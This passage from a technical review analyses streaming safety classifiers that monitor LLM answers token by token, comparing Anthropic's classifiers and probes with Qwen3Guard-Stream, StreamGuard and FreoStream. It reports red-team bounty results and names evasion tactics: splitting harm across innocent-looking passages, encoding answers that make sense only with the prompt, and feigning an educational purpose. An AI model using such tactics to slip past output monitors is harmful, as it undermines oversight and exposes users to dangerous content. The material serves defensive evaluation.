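$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. A well-trained classifier should therefore output the probability that an answer with this beginning turns out harmful, which is trajectory detection. If half of the training answers that begin "To treat the child's fever, give" continue with an overdose, the ideal score after "give" is 0.5. StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' own moderator, estimates a similar probability from several sampled continuations of each prefix instead of one recorded ending.

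The probability holds only for the mix of answers in the training data. Harmful answers are presumably much more common there than in ordinary chats, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean even odds in a live product.

Using the highest score so far also weakens the forecast. Suppose two answers share their first $m$ tokens and then continue for $n$ more, one harmfully and the other harmlessly, and the classifier judges everything after the split perfectly. With ordinary scores, the best value for the shared opening is 0.5. With the running maximum, the harmless answer carries the penalty for that score until its last token, so the best value drops to

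$$s = \frac{m}{2m+n}$$

For an opening of 40 tokens followed by 160 more, that is 0.17. The later stage of training therefore pushes the classifier to wait for clearer evidence, which protects harmless answers but reduces early warning.

### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to break it, of whom about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get ten forbidden questions answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. After an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, none of the 113 submitted reports succeeded on all ten questions. But the prototype was far too strict for a real product, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

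One report seemed to succeed at first. The output classifier had detected the harmful content, but a bug let the system send up to 128 more tokens afterward, which is over six seconds of text at 20 tokens a second.

To compare the parts of the system, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
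| Safety training of the model | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier accounts for most of the improvement, which leaves few cases for testing the output classifier. The first row is low because many participants reworded the questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.

A second system used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks asking about chemical weapons from 86% to below 5%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It had a larger effect on chemistry, blocking an extra 3.4% of 1,000 ordinary chemistry conversations and wrongly flagging 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

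The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The estimate assumes that they read complete answers, but the output classifier reads only about 3% of the text, because the sampled conversations averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Even if streaming made the output classifier's share five times as expensive, the classifiers would add only about 27%.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the output classifier stopped answers early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks. For each answer that the output classifier stopped, they asked a language model whether the text up to that point was already harmful. The text was harmful in 117 cases, which they report as 1.17% of attempts. This percentage understates how often the output classifier stops an answer too late, because the 10,000 attempts include attacks that the input classifier blocked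 before any answer appeared. The share of late stops among the answers that the output classifier stopped would be more useful, but the paper doesn't give it.

### Reading the answer with its conversation

The output classifier receives the whole answer so far, so splitting content across chunks doesn't hide it. But unlike NeMo's checks, it doesn't receive the user's question, so it can miss that a dose is too high for a child if only the question mentions the child.

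Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers can exploit this gap. Some spread harmful content over passages that look harmless on their own. Others get the model to disguise its answer so that it makes sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks often make the model less capable, by varying amounts. On GPQA's hardest subset, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

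Anthropic's solution is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then the answer in batches of tokens, using the conversation as context each time. It reuses stored computations to limit the compute this takes. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier already worked well in this role.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier with the older pair of classifiers in another round of paid attacks. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half the usual detail on more than five of eight questions. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because at the older pair's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average,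 and two or fewer about one time in five by chance.

As with SCM, a classifier that reads the prompt risks judging the prompt instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues found this problem in the first version of their moderator. In 97.8% of the unsafe answers in its training data, the harm began at the first token, so its labels were almost the same as final-answer labels. When tested on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They then trained it on 106,043 more answers, including many that turned harmful partway through, and averaged the old and new versions of the model. Its average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

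Cunningham and colleagues don't report a similar test for the exchange classifier. The shortcut would probably do less harm in that classifier, since Anthropic wants to block requests for weapons instructions anyway. It would be a bigger problem for a medical chatbot, which should be able to answer questions about overdoses safely.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious exchanges

The exchange classifier took 50% more computation to run than the older pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Its false alarms therefore use some computation but don't interrupt the user, so it can be much more sensitive than a classifier that blocks text itself. A miss is more serious, because the larger classifier never receives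 the exchange.

If the large classifier costs $C$ per exchange, the small one about a third as much, and a share $f$ of exchanges reaches the large one, the average cost is

$$\frac{C}{3} + fC$$

With $f$ at about 10%, this comes to $0.43C$, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. The total compute for Anthropic's classifiers fell by a factor of 5.4. A more efficient large classifier accounted for a factor of three, and the two-stage design contributed the remaining factor of roughly two.

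Paid participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of their attacks produced answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unprotected model's. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Giving harmless openings less weight

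The small classifier accounted for most of the remaining computation, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe. The guarded model already computes hidden states as it generates text, and the probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

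The probe also learns from final-answer labels, but with a different loss. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a harmful and a harmless answer share a harmless opening, the ordinary loss pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5. That score is a reasonable forecast of how the answer will end, but it is too high for text that is still harmless. They wanted a loss that would not penalize the probe for scoring such openings as harmless.

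At each token, the probe produces a raw score, positive if harm seems more likely than not and negative otherwise. Training averages the latest 16 raw scores to give $\bar z_t$, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. Each position then gets the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t / \tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'} / \tau}}, \qquad \tau = 1$$

and the loss is the weighted sum of the errors at all positions. Suppose a harmful answer has 100 opening positions with an average score of −4 and then 20 positions with a score of 4. With equal weights, the opening would make up 83% of the total. With the new weights, it makes up about 0.2%, so the label "harmful" barely affects it. In a harmless answer with 119 positions at −4 and one at 4, the single high score gets 96% of the weight. The training therefore strongly discourages false alarms while leaving the probe free to treat a harmless opening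 as harmless.

This moves the method from forecasting toward detecting harm once it appears. The averaging also adds a short delay. If the raw scores jump from −4 to 4, the 16-token average takes nine tokens to rise above zero, which is just under half a second at 20 tokens a second. The live system uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens and stores only one number.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with each classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, almost matching a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse, and the new loss also worked better than the running maximum from the first paper. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific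 requests more often.

The probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The final system therefore keeps the probe's score after escalation:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

### Cost and refusals in production

Anthropic ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with the earlier designs, with compute shown as a percentage of what the older pair of classifiers used.

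| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computation the older classifiers used, not of the computation used to run Claude. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the additional computation at about 1%.

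Cunningham and colleagues' system refused 0.05%, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the older design. Both intermediate systems refused even less. The paper makes the fall look larger by comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper. The reduction in computation is much clearer than the fall in refusals.

The robustness figures are harder to compare because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds, and the final system's rate is based on a single successful attack. Together, the three newer designs had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. All of these tests concern weapons, so they are weak evidence of how well the same method would handle medical advice or harassment.

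### When a classifier stops an answer

OpenAI also used two stages in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the company's reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that needs more compute examines it. Recognising the topic is easier than recognising an attack, but ordinary biology homework can also trigger the second check.

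Anthropic has since extended its two-stage design to cybersecurity, according to the security company NeuralTrust. In Claude Opus 5, a probe first screens the model's internal state. The safeguards let users look for weaknesses in source code but not in compiled programs.

A conversation can continue on another model after a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's apps can opt into automatic switching, which sends a blocked request to another model. Anthropic charges for the new response at the second model's rates and gives a credit because that model can't reuse the first one's stored computations. For developers using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* recommends a similar switch to Opus 4.8, either on Anthropic's servers or in the developer's own software.

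Switching models makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user can still get an answer. But if the block comes midway through a streamed answer, the application has to remove or mark the unfinished text so the user doesn't mistake it for the beginning of the second model's answer.

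## Finding the onset or forecasting it: Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard

Anthropic's classifiers learn from how each training answer ended, so every prefix of a harmful answer gets the same label. Two other moderators learn from labels that change during the answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, learns to recognise the onset, the point where an answer first becomes a violation. StreamGuard, from the Japanese company SB Intuitions, learns to forecast how likely an unfinished answer is to end in harm. Both teams make their labels by having language models finish the same prefix many times.

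### A verdict at every token

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, present two kinds of moderator, each in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete text and writes its verdict in words. Qwen3Guard-Stream reads the prompt, then the answer as it arrives, and gives a verdict after every token. Each verdict uses all the text so far, so splitting a violation across chunks doesn't hide it.

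Qwen3Guard-Stream is a language model with small classification layers, called heads, on top. At each token of the answer, the heads turn the model's hidden state $h$ into two sets of probabilities:

$$x = \text{LayerNorm}(W_{\text{pre}}h), \qquad y_{\text{risk}} = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{risk}}x), \qquad y_{\text{cat}} = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{cat}}x)$$

Each $W$ is a table of learned weights, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The risk labels are "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The category labels cover eight types of harm, such as violence and copyright violation. A separate pair of heads classifies the prompt once, at its last token.

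This design takes little compute because the model processes each token only once. Lenin and colleagues chose a similar head for HaloGuard 2.0, since a moderator that writes a verdict at every token multiplies the compute it needs by the length of the verdict.

The "controversial" label is for content that some policies allow and others forbid. Zhao and colleagues trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on one half of their data, ran both on the other half and labelled as controversial the examples on which the classifiers disagreed. They then swapped the halves to label the rest. An operator can choose a strict setting, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose one, which treats it as safe. Neither setting suits every policy. When the 8B version checks prompts, the strict setting has an F1 of 85.7 on the Aegis benchmark and the loose one 75.5, but on ToxicChat the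 strict setting has 75.3 and the loose one 80.1.

Guard models are somewhat less accurate when they judge unfinished text. Zhao and colleagues report that Stream's F1 is on average about two points lower than Gen's, but their averages use whichever setting did better on each benchmark, which an operator can't know in advance. Kavumba and colleagues use the strict setting throughout and average six sets of answers. In their results, the 8B Gen model scores 83.6 and the 8B Stream model 80.4, a gap of 3.2 points.

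Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row, to avoid stopping an answer because of one odd token. This rule doesn't let mistakes far apart in a long answer add up, unlike SCM's running count. Waiting for the second token takes 0.05 seconds at 20 tokens a second.

### Locating the first unsafe token

To train the heads, Zhao and colleagues needed the onset of every unsafe answer in their data. People often disagree about the exact token, so the team automated the search with two tests at each token:

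1. Several language models continue the answer from that token, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judges each completed version. The token passes if at least 85% of the versions are unsafe or controversial.
2. A large general-purpose model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads only the prefix, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The token passes if the text is already unsafe as it stands.

The onset is the first token that passes both tests. Everything before it gets the label "safe", and everything from it onwards gets the label of the whole answer. Zhao and colleagues chose 85% because it agreed well with human judgments in a pilot experiment.

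They added the second test because sampling alone can exaggerate the danger. If a user asks for something harmful, models may write a harmful continuation of almost any opening, even a single innocent word.

Since a token has to pass both tests, sampling can place the onset later than the judge alone would, but never earlier. For example, a judge that reads only "Antibiotics cure flu within two days" might label it unsafe. But if most of the sampled continuations refute the myth, fewer than 85% are unsafe, so the claim doesn't count as the onset. The labels therefore involve a little forecasting, which helps prevent premature alarms, but they don't train the moderator to raise an alarm before a violation.

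The labels also stay unsafe to the end of the answer, even if the last sentence is sensible advice. This fits Schneider's condition that later text can't repair a violation, and it does no harm in a moderator whose only action is to stop the answer.

The sampling takes a lot of computation. With ten continuations per token, an answer of 400 tokens would need 4,000 continuations, each with its own verdict. *NExT-Guard* (2026) avoids this computation with a streaming moderator that needs no token labels or training.

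### Forecasting from sampled continuations

Kavumba and colleagues, who presented StreamGuard in April 2026, don't look for an onset at all. They define the value of a prefix as the expected harmfulness of the finished answer:

$$V^*(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[\mathcal{O}(x,\, y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix, $\tilde y$ is a possible continuation, and $\|$ denotes concatenation. The judge $\mathcal{O}$ scores the completed answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The distribution $q$ gives the probability of each continuation.

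Nobody can work through every possible continuation, so Kavumba and colleagues sample $M$ of them and take the average score:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\left(x,\, y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde y^{(m)}\right)$$

They use 16 continuations, four each from two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. If the judge scores 12 of them as fully harmful and 4 as harmless, the training target is

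$$\hat v_t = \frac{12 \times 1 + 4 \times 0}{16} = 0.75$$

Another 16 samples from the same prefix would give a slightly different number, typically within about 0.1 of the true value.

Suppose an answer reads "The usual advice is too cautious. To treat the child's fever, give four adult tablets every hour." The table compares the two kinds of label for this answer, using invented counts.

| Prefix ends with | Harmful continuations | Onset label | StreamGuard's target |
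|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 of 16 | safe | 0.06 |
| "too cautious." | 9 of 16 | safe | 0.56 |
| "fever, give" | 12 of 16 | safe | 0.75 |
| "four adult tablets" | 15 of 16 | unsafe | 0.94 |

Anthropic's method would label all four prefixes harmful. StreamGuard's target for "The" is low because most answers that start this way turn out harmless. Averaging the final labels of all answers with such a common opening gives much the same probability. But most longer prefixes occur only once in the data, so using 16 endings instead of one makes their labels far less noisy.

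At "fever, give", the two approaches differ. The text contains nothing forbidden, so an onset detector should not flag it. StreamGuard should flag it, since its default threshold is 0.5. StreamGuard also uses Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule of two tokens in a row.

StreamGuard computes its score from the hidden state with a single linear layer, $V_\theta = \sigma(Wh_t + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. At each position that has a target, the error is

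$$\ell_t = -\tilde v_t \log V_\theta - (1-\tilde v_t)\log(1-V_\theta)$$

The target $\tilde v_t$ is the sampled average, except at the last token, where it is the answer's actual label. Training minimises the error averaged over the positions in each answer and then over the answers. As with final labels, the error is smallest when the score equals the target.

Kavumba and colleagues tried labelling only about every eighth token with a target, which reduces the number of continuations needed for a 400-token answer from 6,400 to about 800. The results hardly changed, as 93.1% of the unsafe test answers were stopped on time, compared with 92.6% under the standard schedule.

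StreamGuard's developers sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because every unsafe answer in their training data follows an unsafe prompt. The data therefore include no unsafe answers to ordinary questions, such as a parent asking about a fever. StreamGuard might still catch such an answer, but its training included no examples of forecasting one.

### The comparison on 813 unsafe answers

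Kavumba and colleagues tested both moderators on response_loc, a set of 813 unsafe answers that the Qwen team published. Human annotators had marked the earliest unsafe sentence in each answer. One four-sentence answer to a question about self-harm begins with general facts, becomes unsafe in the second sentence and ends with ordinary safety advice.

An alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence. The false alarm rates come from a different dataset, XSTest-Resp, whose harmless answers use many of the same words as harmful requests.

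| Moderator | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, loose | 88.7% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| StreamGuard, 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B, strict | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| StreamGuard, 0.3B | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 11.6% |

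At 8B, StreamGuard stopped about 22 more answers on time than the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream and missed about 24 fewer. The difference in false alarms is too small to be meaningful, because StreamGuard's rate varied by 0.3 points between training runs. The smaller 3B StreamGuard stopped answers on time slightly more often than the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream but also raised more false alarms.

StreamGuard catches more answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream but does not catch them sooner. Of the answers each 8B moderator caught, StreamGuard caught 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 97.6% on time. This is surprising because StreamGuard's main selling point is early warning.

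The test set is part of the reason. Only about 73 of its 813 answers (9%) have a harmless opening sentence before the marked one. All 813 are unsafe, so a moderator that stopped every answer at the second token would score 100%.

The 0.3B StreamGuard is close to a practical example of this. It is a weak moderator, averaging an F1 of 75.3 on other sets of answers, against 80.4 for the strict 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream. Yet it beats that model on response_loc, while raising two and a half times as many false alarms.

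Kavumba and colleagues also count an alarm in the harmless part of an answer as on time. Their on-time figures for the strict versions range from 88% to 91%. Zhao and colleagues used a stricter measure and found that the first flagged token fell inside the marked sentence in nearly 86% of cases. If the two teams' counts are comparable, the difference of two to five points comes from alarms raised before the marked sentence. Such alarms are possible only in the 9% of answers with a later onset, so even a moderator trained on onsets may have stopped a quarter to a half of those answers too early.

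The table gives false alarm rates of 5.4% for the loose setting and 4.6% for the strict one. These can't both be right, because the strict setting flags everything the loose setting flags on the same answers, plus controversial content. The two figures may be swapped. In Zhao and colleagues' own results, the loose 8B version has the higher F1 on this set, while in Kavumba and colleagues' results the strict version does. If the false alarm rates are swapped, StreamGuard's advantage over the strict setting is larger than the table shows, at 4.5% against 5.4%.

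Besides their labels, the two moderators differ in their base models and training data. This StreamGuard is built on Llama 3 and Qwen3Guard-Stream on Qwen3. StreamGuard's training data include the official training portions of WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, three of the six collections on which Kavumba and colleagues compare average F1. StreamGuard averages 81.9 to Qwen3Guard-Stream's 80.4, but on HarmBench, which isn't in its training data, it scores 83.3 to Qwen3Guard-Stream's 85.0.

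A strict 8B version of Qwen3Guard also judged the continuations used to train StreamGuard. This doesn't bias the comparison much, because Qwen3Guard-Gen also helped label Qwen3Guard-Stream's training data. But StreamGuard learned Qwen3Guard's standard for what is harmful, including its mistakes, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

Kavumba and colleagues also stress that their training targets belong to stretches of text and so work for models with different tokenizers. They trained Gemma and Qwen models on targets made for Llama 3, and a 1B Gemma version missed only 3.5% of the unsafe answers. The contrast they draw with onset labels seems overstated, because an onset recorded as a character position would also carry over to another model, to within about a token.

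StreamGuard is fast enough to run alongside the model it checks. The 8B version took 9.5 milliseconds per verdict, only slightly less than the 9.8 milliseconds an 8B Llama 3 model took to write a token on the same type of processor. A 70B Llama 3 model took 99.2 milliseconds per token, which leaves much more time for the check.

### Average, worst case and choice of models

Kavumba and colleagues also varied how they turned the 16 scores into a target and which models wrote the continuations. These experiments provide better evidence about forecasting than the comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream, because the rest of the training stayed the same.

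| Target | Continuations from | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average score | four models | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| maximum score | four models | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| minimum score | four models | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| average score | Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| average score | Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

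With the maximum, one harmful continuation is enough to mark a prefix as harmful. If 5% of the answers that begin with a prefix are harmful, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is harmful is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%. A harmless prefix such as "The" would then often get a target of 1. StreamGuard catches more unsafe answers this way, but its false alarms rise by half, and its F1 on WildGuard's test answers drops from 77.8 to 71.2.

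With the minimum, a prefix counts as harmful only if all 16 continuations are. This label roughly marks whether a violation has already happened, since text that breaks the rules usually stays in violation however it continues. Using it raises the share of late alarms from 2.5% to 9.0%, which is better evidence that forecasting brings earlier alarms than anything in the comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream. The test is imperfect, though, because one mistaken "harmless" verdict among the 16 is enough to remove a real violation from the training data.

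StreamGuard's results depend on which models generate the continuations, more than Kavumba and colleagues suggest when they call the method robust. With continuations from Qwen2.5 7B alone, StreamGuard stopped 85.9% of the answers on time, fewer than Qwen3Guard-Stream did. With continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, it stopped 93.8%. That difference of about eight points is about three times StreamGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream.

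Whether an answer is likely to end in harm depends on which model writes the rest of it. A model that usually refuses dangerous requests will bring many more bad beginnings to a safe end than a more compliant one will. StreamGuard's score is a forecast for a mixture of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, so an operator whose chatbot is more cautious than that mixture should expect too many alarms, and one whose chatbot is more compliant should expect too few. The operator could sample continuations from the chatbot itself, but would have to repeat the sampling whenever the chatbot changed.

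### Stopping answers that would have ended harmlessly

StreamGuard stops every answer with a forecast of 0.75, although one in four of them would have ended harmlessly. Better training can't remove these false alarms, because the model writing the answer picks its next tokens partly at random, so the ending isn't settled when the alarm comes. Even a perfect forecaster would regularly stop answers that were still acceptable, which a perfect onset detector would never do.

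The main evidence against this objection is the false alarm rate on XSTest-Resp, where forecasting did no worse than onset detection at the 8B model size. But XSTest-Resp tests whether alarming words mislead a moderator. It contains few answers that look dangerous at first and turn out to be safe, such as one that quotes a medical myth to refute it.

A more direct test would be to have the model finish each stopped answer several times and count the harmless endings. Kavumba and colleagues made their training targets in the same way, but they don't report such a count for StreamGuard's alarms.

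The value of an early alarm depends on whether the system shows text before the moderator has judged it. If the system holds each piece of text until it has been judged, an onset detector can stop the answer before the harmful words appear, and a forecaster adds little except some saved computation. If the system shows text first, the user has already read the beginning of the violation when the onset detector raises its alarm. With a wrong dose of medicine, those few words may be enough to cause harm, so stopping at "fever, give" could be worth some false alarms.

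Early alarms are also harder to justify to the person whose answer disappeared, because there may be no offending passage to show, as there is with an onset detector. The only evidence for a forecast may be a sentence such as "The usual advice is too cautious."

An alarm can trigger a retry instead of ending the answer. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a method that keeps a 40-token buffer, deletes the latest text after an alarm and has the model try again, up to five times. They tested it with Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and a language model grading the answers also rated their quality higher.

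The retries made users wait for an extra 70 tokens on average, or 3.5 seconds at 20 tokens a second. The wait should be much shorter on ordinary questions, because alarms would be rare. A forecaster would work well with retries, since a false alarm would delay the answer by a few seconds instead of blocking it.

### Using the forecast to cancel an alarm

*FreoStream*, from June 2026, instead uses a forecast to decide whether an existing alarm was a mistake. In its example of over-blocking, a moderator cuts off an answer about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose". The paper also addresses jailbreaks that hide a harmful request behind harmless wording, so that no single token looks suspicious.

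The system starts from the 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When that model flags a token, the system runs a verifier, which is a second copy of the model with some additional trained weights. The verifier summarises what the rest of the answer will probably contain, reasons about whether the whole answer would be safe and gives a verdict. The system stops the answer only if the verifier confirms the flag.

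The team trained the verifier on 6,240 examples, mostly answers that the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream had flagged. GPT-4o read each answer up to the flagged token and predicted the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the predictions with the real endings, and the team discarded any predictions that didn't match. About two fifths of the examples are harmless answers to sensitive-sounding questions, which teach the verifier to recognise false alarms.

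The team also retrained the token-level moderator to catch more jailbreaks. They wanted it to benefit from the verifier's reasoning examples without learning irrelevant skills such as predicting text. In training, a gradient is the direction in which a step changes the model's weights. Their method takes the gradient $g^r$ from the reasoning examples, keeps only the part that points along the gradient $g^s$ from ordinary token labels, and adds the two:

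$$g^{SA} = g^s + \lambda_1 c\, g^s = (1 + \lambda_1 c)\, g^s, \qquad c = \frac{\langle g^r, g^s\rangle}{\|g^s\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\langle g^r, g^s\rangle$ measures how much the two gradients agree, $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The right-hand form shows that the reasoning examples change the length of each step but not the line along which it moves. Much of the improvement may therefore come from further training on token labels, many of them for jailbroken answers.

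The team tested the system on answers from GPT-4o, using four kinds of jailbreak and four sets of harmless but sensitive questions. GPT-5 judged the results.

| Moderator | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 23.9% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| FreoStream without the verifier | 12.0% | 28.7% |
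| FreoStream without the retraining | 17.1% | 7.1% |

The last two rows show that the verifier and the retraining addressed different problems. The verifier cut over-blocking by three quarters. It didn't reduce missed jailbreaks, and couldn't have, because it runs only after an alarm and can only cancel it. The retraining reduced successful jailbreaks but left over-blocking almost unchanged. *FreoStream* attributes both problems to the missing future text, but its results support this only for over-blocking.

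The improvement was smaller with answers from DeepSeek-R1, where over-blocking fell from 19.4% to 9.4%. Some of the test material resembles the training material, including two of the four jailbreak methods and one of the four sets of harmless questions. The gains also appear on the unfamiliar tests, which suggests that they are real. There is no comparison with StreamGuard, so it is unclear which use of forecasting works better.

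The verifier can also cancel alarms too readily. In one published example, a user asks for a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud, supposedly for education. The token-level moderator raises an alarm, and the verifier cancels it because the stated purpose is educational. The team counts this as a corrected false alarm, but claiming an educational purpose is a common way to get a harmful answer.

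Checking an alarm also takes time. The verifier can write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict, while the model continues the answer. An operator has to hold that text back or accept that the user may read it. In the published measurements, the total running time is close to that of the original moderator, but they don't cover how much harmful text gets through before the verifier confirms an alarm.

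## Reading the model's internal state during generation

Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard are language models, so an operator has to run a second model alongside the one writing the answer. The second model repeats much of the chat model's work, because the chat model has already computed a hidden state for every token of the same text at each layer. A probe, like the one Anthropic runs before its larger classifier, reads those hidden states instead.

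A probe, like Qwen3Guard-Stream, can still detect a violation that is split across chunks. The hidden states may also help forecast where the output is heading, because the model computes them to predict what comes next.

ShieldHead (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is a simple detector of this kind. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small classifier beside the layer that picks the next token. The classifier reads the same final hidden state as that layer and gives every token a safety score. Later detectors mostly change which states the classifier reads, what it remembers from earlier tokens, or how it learns without a label for each token.

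### Does the state show where an answer is heading?

The most direct test is in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, by Ant Group's Sing Team. Their detector, SingProbe, reads hidden states from three layers of the chat model. The team gave it 500 prompts, each with the start of an answer that was still safe, and recorded its score where the text stopped. The chat model then finished each answer eight times, and a separate moderator judged the results. Overall, 12% of the continuations turned unsafe, but the rate was about 2% in the group with the lowest scores and 43% in the group with the highest.

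There was no harmful text yet for SingProbe to react to, but it could have been reacting to the prompt. A dangerous question makes both a high score and a harmful ending more likely, and the 500 cases mix 350 from unsafe examples with 150 from safe ones.

In a second experiment, the team held the prompt fixed. They chose 16 safe beginnings that the model continued safely only some of the time, and sampled 24 continuations of each, all 64 tokens long. They used SingProbe to score each continuation at its end, then had the model finish it eight times. Discarding the highest-scoring half of the continuations reduced the share of unsafe endings from 76% to 53%. This is close to the minimum of 52%, which would require every discarded ending to be unsafe. But the team didn't check whether the 64 new tokens were still safe, so SingProbe may have detected harm that had already begun.

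Even if the first result is a genuine forecast, it would be a poor reason to stop an answer, because 57% of the continuations in the highest-scoring group ended safely.

### Kelp: carrying risk from one token to the next

ShieldHead scores each token using only the model's internal state at that token. Li, Wu and colleagues at Alibaba object that this state is tuned for choosing the next word, and that a harmful passage may be brief and come in the middle of an answer. Their detector, Kelp, therefore keeps a small memory that it updates as the answer grows.

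At each token, Kelp compresses the hidden state and combines it with the old memory $s_{t-1}$ to get a candidate memory $\hat s_t$. It then mixes the two:

$$s'_t = (1 - z_t) \odot s_{t-1} + z_t \odot \hat s_t$$

Kelp computes the gate $z_t$, whose entries are between 0 and 1, from the new token and the old memory. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If one entry of the memory is 0.2 and the candidate is 1, a gate of 0.1 moves the memory to 0.28 and a gate of 0.8 moves it to 0.84. Kelp can therefore overwrite the memory quickly when the evidence is strong and change it slowly when the evidence is weak. The memory starts from a summary of the prompt, and a final layer turns the memory into a score for each token.

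Kelp also pushes the memory slightly further in the direction it is already moving, which Li, Wu and colleagues present as a way to anticipate rising risk:

$$s_t = s'_t + \Delta t\,(s'_t - s_{t-1})$$

In use, $\Delta t$ is 1/2048, which lengthens each step by 0.05%. That is far too little to forecast anything. Kelp accumulates evidence, and any early warning has to come from the hidden states.

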